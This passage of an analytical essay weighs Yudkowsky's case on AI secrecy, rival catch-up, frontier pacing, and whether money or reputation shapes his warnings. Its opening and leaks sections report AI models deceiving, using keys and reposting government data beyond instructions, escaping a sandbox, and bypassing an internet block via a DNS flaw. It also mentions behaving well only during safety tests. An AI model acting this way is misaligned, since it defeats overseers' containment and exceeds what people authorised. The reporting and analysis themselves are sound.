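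Events in 2026 gave some evidence against the optimistic prediction. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. A few days earlier, Condon (2026) had reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents had found and used developer keys for Department of Education data, although the data turned out to be public. Agents had also gone beyond their instructions by taking freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and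 posting it elsewhere online.

None of this was an attempt to kill anyone, and OpenAI caught Astra's faults before the public could use it. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably say this is what they expect. They think AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can sometimes resist control but can't defeat humanity. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. Developers would have time during that stage to observe and correct problems.

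How much developers learn from failures depends on whether they can see them. Engineers made aircraft safer partly because crashes are obvious. If an AI system recognises a safety test and behaves well only until it is over, its developers won't see the failure they need to correct. Slower progress also helps, because developers can make many more corrections in a middle stage that lasts ten years than in one that lasts ten months.

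No experiment on present models can directly test whether a method that works on systems people can overpower will also work on systems they can't. But a company could run a partial test by choosing a safety method in advance, applying it unchanged to its next, more capable model, and publishing the result. Success on the first attempt over several generations would be good evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If every new model needed new fixes, that would support his view, even if the fixes always worked.

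### How quickly rivals catch up

Yudkowsky's claim that a leak would let rivals build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour is still untested, but people can estimate how far apart the developers are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He gave no method, and he was explaining how damaging a delay at his own company would be, so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small.

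The research organisation Epoch AI measures the gap more systematically. It rates models on a common scale of capability and counts the months between a closed model setting a record and a model with open weights matching its score. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at about three months. This may understate the real lag, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and the figure is now more than a year old. Still, the leaders had clearly not gained a large lead by then. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, had predicted that the front-runner's advantage would start compounding around the end of 2025, but several companies were then at about the same level.

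The leading companies already keep most of their methods private, so these figures measure how fast others catch up despite secrecy. A short lag therefore doesn't show that secrecy is pointless. The value of secrecy is the difference between the present lag and the lag there would be if companies published everything, which nobody has measured. If rivals now take nine months to catch up and would take three with full instructions, secrecy delays them by six months. If they would still need eight months because they are waiting for chips, it delays them by only one.

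A month's lead may also be worth more than it used to be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen (here, OpenAI's own code). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a rival three months behind has the same gap in loss as one 21 months behind had before.

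The rival's models aren't necessarily 21 months worse at useful work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that progress on measures of what models can do has not sped up as much. Much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems and behaving well. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A rival who copied only the pretraining method would miss much of what makes the leading models good.

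*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the most direct recent evidence on what rivals would need. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that capabilities have grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

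At the speed Scher and colleagues assumed for the draft treaty, sixteen H100 chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, and 10,000 chips would perform 10^26 in about four months. Those 10,000 chips would cost around $300 million at 2025 prices. Hobbyists can't afford that, but a good many companies and most governments can, and most of them don't know how to use the chips to build a model as good as Claude. If Kaplan is right, this lack of knowledge is now a large part of what holds them back, so the case for keeping methods secret is stronger than it was when the leaders won mainly by buying more chips.

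The same fact makes a treaty harder to enforce. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user described Kaplan's figures as "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Under one such plan, researchers could safely publish their methods because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them, but this fails when small clusters are enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may well have used more computing power. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips, but it then faces the problem of keeping ideas from spreading.

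"Algorithmic progress" also covers both model designs and training data, which leak in different ways. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on various combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. An engineer can describe a new design in conversation but can't pass on a huge, carefully filtered collection of text that way. If the result holds at the frontier, careless talk is less dangerous than Yudkowsky feared and stolen files are more dangerous. However, the experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than 10^26, and left out reinforcement learning.

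The difference in scale matters because some ideas help much only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A leak of that idea would hardly help a small group, but would help a government or a rich competitor a great deal.

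Kaplan also described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a company may have to try dozens of ideas on expensive machines before it finds one that works. Secrecy should therefore hold back poorer groups more than rich ones, since a rich competitor can afford to repeat the search. By publishing the numbers, Kaplan also let competitors know that a frontier model can take less computing power than most outsiders had assumed, which is the sort of hint Yudkowsky counts as a withdrawal from the timeline commons.

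### How well AI secrets have kept

Yudkowsky expected ordinary companies to leak, and several have. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan. The leak is weak evidence about a laboratory that shares its weights with nobody, but it shows that restricting access to trusted researchers can easily fail.

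Insiders and hackers have also taken methods from AI companies. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account over roughly a year while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, who learned of the breach from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

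Rivals can copy a model without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600 by training a small version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Such a copy can't do everything the original can, but companies have since tried distillation on a far larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

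A company that sells access to a model therefore lets others copy some of the model's abilities, even if it guards the weights perfectly. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies were falling behind as a result, but gave no figures. If the commenter is right, companies can at least partly prevent this copying without giving up their customers.

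Other secrets lose their value because someone else finds the same answer. OpenAI unveiled its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and kept both the method and the model's full chain of reasoning private. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with open weights and a paper explaining how R1 was trained. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek did have the advantage of knowing that such a model was possible, which Yudkowsky had warned was valuable in itself. Keeping the method secret gained OpenAI about four months at most, and it had no effect on whatever DeepSeek had already worked out before September.

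These cases can't show what proportion of AI secrets leak, because outsiders never hear about the ones that don't and may not hear about successful thefts either. The OpenAI hack stayed private for over a year, and a competent intelligence agency would leave fewer traces than that hacker did. The record is good evidence that ordinary corporate security fails fairly often. It is much weaker evidence about the isolated machines and vetted staff that Yudkowsky called adequate, since no AI company is known to have kept such precautions in place for years.

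The models themselves have become another risk. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental OpenAI models got around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. There is no sign that they carried any secrets out, but a system that can get online against its makers' wishes could in principle send out its own weights. Systems that are good at finding keys and security flaws also make theft easier for anyone who controls them, so amateurs with a capable agent may be able to steal secrets that would have been safe from them in 2017.

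AI companies evidently believe that some secrets are still worth keeping. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's account of that evidence, and the evaluators found much of it open to several interpretations.

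### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

A secret lead helps nobody if the leader uses it to move faster. Yudkowsky responded to this by demanding that trustworthy people be in command, while his critics doubt that any company would hold back for long under commercial pressure. Whether a company would hold back was mostly a hypothetical question until 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly slowed down.

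OpenAI slowed its training after things had gone wrong. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an attack by its systems on the AI start-up Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, for 11 days. Condon reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again as further issues emerged.

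By its own account, Anthropic delayed its next model without an accident prompting it. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post questioned whether this was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and might have used the time and chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling. Outsiders would need to see the company's earlier plans to settle the matter.

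Even a sincere delay can do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used it to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone those capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run, but most of the work that leads to better models continued.

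Waiting periods do better. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives. The paper's results and Lifland's median estimates are as follows:

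| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland's figures are for 60 to 90) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays can be longer than the wait itself because the company waits again after each new model, and each late model delays its successor. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this isn't independent confirmation because both come from the same forecasting model. If that forecasting model is wrong about how much AI speeds up AI research, both sets are wrong.

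Amodei (2026) first called for a slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50, and now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure.

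Six weeks is less trivial relative to a company's lead than relative to the danger. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, the delay could use up almost half of its lead. The events of 2026 show that companies will give up weeks, at least when their own systems have alarmed them or they want to set an example. But neither company had the secure two-year lead that Yudkowsky considered adequate, so these events don't show what a leader in that position would do.

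A company can withhold a model from the public without using its lead to work on safety. When Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI shelved Astra, they gave up sales and reduced the chance of misuse. But a company can still use a model it doesn't sell to develop the next one, which may extend its lead without advancing its safety research. The waiting periods therefore apply to internal research as well as products.

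Competition also gives a well-meaning company a reason not to slow down alone. The commenter who defended Anthropic imagined that things had about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moved quickly and 60% if a competitor did. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic has a 50% chance of finishing first, and that slowing down would cut this to 25%. If it doesn't slow down, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If it does, the overall chance is still 70%, even if the extra time makes its own system perfectly safe, so Anthropic gains nothing by slowing down. The reasoning is valid, but every company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and then none of them slows down.

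In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead on many occasions for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also argues that by staying at the front to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence.

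Lifland and Amodei agree that slowing down would help, and disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to stop AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The American government was not inclined to do so that autumn. In September, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI's dangers, President Trump gave America's lead as a reason to keep going, telling reporters that the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes".

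## The charge that money shapes his warnings

Yudkowsky earns about $600,000 a year from an institute funded by donations, and its donors give because they fear AI. If he announced that superintelligence would probably be safe, most of them would have no reason to keep giving, and he might lose his job. Even an honest person with that much to lose may judge reassuring evidence more harshly than alarming evidence without noticing.

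Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, debated financial motives under the essay by Barnett and colleagues. One reader found it hard to trust a case against AI doom from people whose company, Mechanize, hopes to automate all valuable work. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, perhaps more strongly. Bouchard argued that Mechanize's founders could use their technical skills in safety work if they changed their minds, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have experience that fits few other jobs.

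Bouchard wanted to show how easily people can make this kind of charge against anyone they disagree with, not to accuse anyone, and gave both sides the benefit of the doubt. Bouchard's version is still the clearest statement of the case against Yudkowsky, because it specifies who pays him, how much, and what he would lose.

### One man or a whole movement

Most of the better-known accusers target a wider group than Yudkowsky alone. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI risk researchers are paid to be doomers and that readers should judge their statements accordingly. He compared them to the supporters of Prohibition in America, including Baptists who sincerely opposed alcohol and bootleggers who profited from the ban. He suspected that some of the people warning about AI fit both descriptions.

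In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further and blamed the American public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" rather than a grassroots campaign.

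Sacks's main evidence that the money worked was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in censorship, economic growth and much else, so the poll can't isolate the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donations had shaped public opinion, one would expect the public to share the donors' fears.

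The claimed sums have since grown. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises a *New York Post* article that cited a 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. According to that report, a network around Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. If the total includes everything Coefficient Giving has funded, it also covers work unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare.

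ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles the institute's tax returns, lists about $62 million in contributions to MIRI from 2010 to 2024. Even if Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion total includes all of that money, MIRI's share is only around 6%.

The charge against the movement is also easier to defend than the charge against Yudkowsky, because it doesn't require anyone to have changed a belief for money. Donors can back people who already agree with them, and the public then hears that view more often. This selection effect probably applies to Yudkowsky, since donors who share his fears pay for his communications team. It helps explain why so many people have heard of him, but it doesn't explain his beliefs.

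### MIRI's accounts

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, signed in November 2025, lists Yudkowsky as board chair and head researcher. MIRI paid him $599,970 that year, plus $12,018 in other compensation. It received $595,907 in contributions, slightly less than it paid him, and $619,340 in investment income. Its total revenue was $1.53 million, and its expenses were $6.51 million.

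Figures from ProPublica put that year in context.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at the end of the year | Yudkowsky's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.24 million | $0.95 million | $2.19 million | $103,120 |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million | $125,000 |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | $149,829 |
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | $166,490 |
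| 2022 | $1.60 million | $5.33 million | $23.76 million | $188,233 |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million | $573,477 |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million | $599,970 |

One forum commenter wrote that MIRI had paid Yudkowsky millions of dollars to prophesy doom. "Millions" is literally true, since he earned about $2.4 million over the eleven years from 2014 to 2024, nearly half of it in the last two.

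In 2024 contributions covered only about 9% of MIRI's spending. The institute was living mostly on money it had raised in 2021. If every donor had stopped giving at the end of 2024, and its costs and other income had stayed the same, it could have carried on for about two years and nine months. (Donors had apparently restricted the use of about $6.25 million of its assets, but most of that was probably a gift that MIRI could start spending in 2025.)

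A donor who disliked something Yudkowsky said in 2024 had little immediate power over him. Yudkowsky had an unusually good chance to soften his views without endangering MIRI, but he kept demanding a ban. This is only weak evidence against the charge that money shapes his warnings, because he could see that MIRI would need donors again before long.

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, while contributions to MIRI fell by a quarter. Newly frightened donors can't have paid for the rise, since that year's gifts fell far short of MIRI's existing costs. But MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, so the drop in contributions is weak evidence about how donors received his message.

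By late 2025 MIRI did need money. It said in its appeal that it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million in reserve. It wanted a reserve of $16 million, enough for two years at its projected budget, so it set out to raise another $6 million. From then on, donors' opinions mattered a good deal more than they had in 2024.

### The donors and their stakes in AI

Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, was one of the institute's best-known early backers. The sums were small then. The institute received $756,002 in total contributions in 2010, and about $3.8 million over the four years to 2013, according to ProPublica. The largest gifts came later, from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency and social media.

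MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* describes the gifts that made 2021 unusual. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who had given $1.01 million in 2017, donated tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million a year until 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million becoming available in 2025. Buterin, who had previously given more than $1 million, gave $4.4 million in 2021.

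MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports the later sums. The fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. A second anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards.

| Donor | Date | Amount | Known stake in a leading AI company |
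|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | 2021 | $15.6 million | Unknown |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early 2026 | $10 million | Anthropic shares, through a foundation |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | About $7.7 million | Moskovitz is its main funder |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | $4.4 million | Unknown |
| Second anonymous donor | Early 2026 | $2.9 million | Unknown |
| About 350 donors to the appeal | December 2025 | $1.8 million | Mostly unknown |
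| Survival and Flourishing Fund | December 2025 | $1.6 million | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |

Two of these donors have money in Anthropic, a company that Yudkowsky wants to stop. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X in September, claims that Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation. By Bass's own valuations, the shares rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

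Bass mainly attacks METR, the organisation that tests AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass says both depend on foundations whose wealth rises with Anthropic's, so both need the company to succeed. In Bass's account, Anthropic's success pays for more talk of doom, and that talk makes the company's products sound powerful and wins support for rules that favour it. The conflict of interest is worth disclosing, but Bass goes too far in describing METR as on Anthropic's payroll, because a grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a salary from that company.

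The theory fits MIRI badly, because Moskovitz and Tallinn appear to have funded a campaign against one of their own investments, Anthropic. Under the draft agreement that MIRI wants governments to sign, Anthropic could not train another frontier model, and its shares would presumably lose most of their value. Regulations that only big companies can afford to follow might well help Anthropic, but a ban would stop the biggest companies first.

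They could still profit if the warnings advertised Anthropic's power and the ban never came. Bouchard described this common suspicion on the forum. He called the idea of a deliberate lie silly, but allowed that people at AI companies may be biased toward talking up doom. The suspicion isn't absurd, since MIRI itself doubts that governments will agree to a halt. But an investor who only wanted publicity could get it more safely from a group that didn't want to shut the company down. The simpler explanation is that both men think AI is dangerous and have put money into several ways of dealing with it.

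If Moskovitz's shares affect Yudkowsky at all, they should make him less critical of Anthropic, because its success leaves his largest recent donor with more to give. TNW makes a similar point about AI safety philanthropy as a whole, which increasingly relies on wealth from the same handful of companies. There is little sign of such softening so far. In May 2026, after Moskovitz's gift, MIRI repeated its warning against anyone building superhuman AI and made no exception for Anthropic.

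The other donors' motives are harder to judge. The two anonymous donors could have stakes in AI companies or their rivals, and outsiders can't check. Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency, and a halt to AI would not obviously add to it. People can also give to gain standing or influence among people they admire.

Given these figures, the charge should probably be about MIRI's reliance on a few very rich donors rather than about profiting from public fear. The appeal and the two gifts that followed raised about $16.3 million, of which Moskovitz gave 61% and the 350 or so donors to the appeal gave 11%. This was after Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestseller and given interviews that drew millions of views. MIRI says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in. So far, the institute has raised more money by convincing a few very rich people than by frightening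 the general public. Its budget therefore depends more on whether those few people stay convinced than on public fear, which may give each of them more influence than a crowd of small donors would have.

### What he would lose by changing his mind

The most common reply on the forum was that $600,000 isn't much money in AI. A commenter who had worked at MIRI as "basically an unproductive intern" reported earning close to Soares's salary. The same person said researchers on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks, start at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Senior researchers at METR, a nonprofit like MIRI, could earn up to $450,000.

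MIRI's accounts partly support this reply. In 2021 it paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902, more than three times what Yudkowsky earned that year. In 2022 three employees earned more than Yudkowsky. The institute was evidently willing to pay high salaries to people who weren't raising the alarm in public. In 2024, however, Yudkowsky's salary was about two and a half times that of Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, or of Soares. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant came closest to him, at about $520,000 including other compensation.

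Another commenter objected that these comparisons all come from an unusually rich industry. Few nonprofits or academic employers outside AI pay nearly as much. The people who pay well for safety research tend to believe that powerful AI is coming soon, so the comparison partly shows that the same belief supports other people's salaries too.

Comparable pay can show that a salary is normal, but not that it has no influence. The incentive depends on what Yudkowsky would lose by changing his mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that he expects to work for another ten years and that MIRI would close if he recanted. Recanting would cost him $4 million if he could earn only $200,000 a year elsewhere. If he could earn $600,000, he would lose no income, though he would have to find a new job.

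Matthew Barnett thought the second case was closer to the truth. He called the claim that money meaningfully influences Yudkowsky's views "very weak", and guessed that Yudkowsky could find work unrelated to AI risk for $600,000 a year with a moderately hard search, but he gave no example of such a job. His opinion deserves some weight because he is an opponent who could have used the charge, and he admitted that he stands to profit far more from his own views. Bouchard doubted that Yudkowsky could do even an entry-level research job at a leading AI company, because Yudkowsky has no known technical skill with modern systems.

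His best-paid alternative might be to sell his endorsement to an AI company. One commenter thought a sincere endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to such a company, because it would help the company hire people who currently stay away on principle. Others thought this was close to nonsense, and one offered in principle to bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for it. The figure looks implausible, but it is reasonable to think that a famous critic who changed sides would be useful to the companies he had criticised, and they can pay more than MIRI's donors.

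He might also keep his present job unless he changed his mind completely. The commenter who defended his salary thought that MIRI's donors would probably keep giving if Yudkowsky decided that extinction was unlikely and turned to a more specific alignment problem. A more moderate MIRI might even attract more donors. That seems plausible if he lowered his estimate from 95% to 30%, which would still frighten most people, but much less plausible if he lowered it to one in a thousand.

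Some readers accepted that he was sincere but thought he should take less money. One considered a $600,000 salary unwise because it could make potential supporters of AI safety distrust him. Another wrote that anyone as worried as Yudkowsky should give away nearly everything above what Soares earns. In 2024 Yudkowsky earned about $363,000 more than Soares, enough to pay for at least one more full-time employee at MIRI. It is fair to question his priorities, but plenty of people sincerely believe in a cause and still keep most of their income.

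### Views that came before the large salary

Yudkowsky formed his main views long before he was well paid. He had turned the institute toward safety by about 2003, and he was arguing for closely held AI research by January 2010. The whole institute spent $644,669 that year. He earned $166,490 in 2021 and $188,233 in 2022, the year he announced "death with dignity". His pay jumped to $573,477 after that, so the increase can't have caused his pessimism.

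For most of that time he also chose a fairly modest income by the standards of his field. Someone whose main aim was money would probably not have spent two decades at a small institute that paid its programmers more than it paid him, its founder.

This reply has limits. Yudkowsky has drawn a salary from an institute concerned with dangerous AI for much of his adult life, so only the large sums came late. A smaller salary can also matter a great deal to someone with few other prospects. And even if he reached his conclusions honestly in 2003, money may have helped to preserve them, because revising them in 2024 could have cost him income.

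Bouchard used Yudkowsky's long record against him, arguing that his core views date from around 2005 and have not changed despite the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Barnett could point to his own public scepticism about AI risk from at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky and Barnett both held their views before those views paid well, but that doesn't settle whether either man has since ignored good evidence against his position. Judging that requires examining the evidence, such as how well current safety methods work.

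### The gift meant to free him

During the forum exchange, one participant claimed that a donor had asked MIRI to pay Yudkowsky a high salary so that he could afford to say AI was safe and shut the institute down. Yudkowsky corrected this, writing that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which had risen in value, directly rather than through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He added that in earlier years he had "been not paid very much at all".

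If this is accurate, at least one supporter worried about the same incentive as Yudkowsky's critics did and tried to weaken it. Savings would help because a person who can pay the rent for several years after losing a job has less reason to keep a belief that the job depends on. The first few years' worth of savings would help most, since most people value that security more than a few extra years of luxury.

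However, the gift would not remove the incentive altogether. Yudkowsky didn't disclose its size. One commenter mentioned about $1 million, apparently as a guess. On the invented figures above, that would cover a quarter of the $4 million he might lose over ten years. Bouchard also asked why, if a comfortable sum frees people from financial motives, so many people suspect Sam Altman or Dario Amodei of having them. A gift can also create loyalties, particularly if the giver shares the recipient's fears.

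Yudkowsky's account is the only evidence of the gift's purpose. He didn't name the donor or say when he received the gift, and he described its purpose as his own understanding, so even he may not know exactly what the donor intended. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. After his correction separated the gift from his salary, nobody in the exchange could say why MIRI paid him so much more than its other leaders.

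### Whether gloom was good for business

Yudkowsky also maintains that his views cost MIRI money. He has written that Open Philanthropy and its allies overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated its danger, and that these opinions determined who received funding. As examples, he cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate for Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for AGI about 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like these, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted one.

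This would have given him an incentive to sound calmer. If Yudkowsky had shaped his forecasts to please donors, he would have moved toward 5% and the 2050s, but he moved the other way. His account is therefore useful evidence against the charge, if he remembers the conversations correctly. To his credit, he asked anyone with contrary evidence to produce it.

Some replies contradicted Yudkowsky's claim that people at Oxford expected AI very late. One commenter said that in 2017 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had a median estimate of 15 years until AGI, and that Ord's book *The Precipice* put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. In a 2017 exercise, eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median dates ranging from 2024 to 2079, with a middle estimate of 2034. These estimates don't show who controlled Open Philanthropy's grants, which was Yudkowsky's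 main question.

MIRI's finances don't settle the question either. Open Philanthropy gave it about $7.7 million in 2020, a large grant for an institute whose leaders it apparently thought too pessimistic. But the grant came before Carlsmith's report, so it is weak evidence about what happened after the report. Contributions collapsed after 2021, as you would expect if Yudkowsky were right, but MIRI wasn't asking the public for money, and its main research was secret and had largely failed. A funder could have turned MIRI down for those reasons, regardless of his forecasts.

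At least until 2021, Yudkowsky's salary gave him a reason to think AI was dangerous but no obvious reason to think extinction was almost certain, because donors were paying generously for work on much smaller risks. That may have changed in 2026, when Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, whose forecasts were calmer, gave $10 million to an institute whose leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%. If Yudkowsky now finds reasons to be less afraid, he has more to lose by admitting it than he did when he first became afraid.

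## The charge that reputation and group loyalty shape his warnings

Yudkowsky would lose standing as well as a salary if he decided that superintelligence was probably safe. He is famous for one prediction, which he has defended for more than twenty years, and many of his admirers respect him because they think he saw the danger first. Several critics think concern for his reputation influences him more than money does.

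Vasco Grilo took this view in the comments under Barnett and colleagues' essay. Grilo made the common assumption that welfare rises with the logarithm of spending. If so, extra money matters less to someone who is already well paid, and doubling an income of $600,000 adds only as much welfare as doubling one of $50,000. Grilo thought Yudkowsky's non-financial rewards mattered more, because some circles treat him rather like a prophet.

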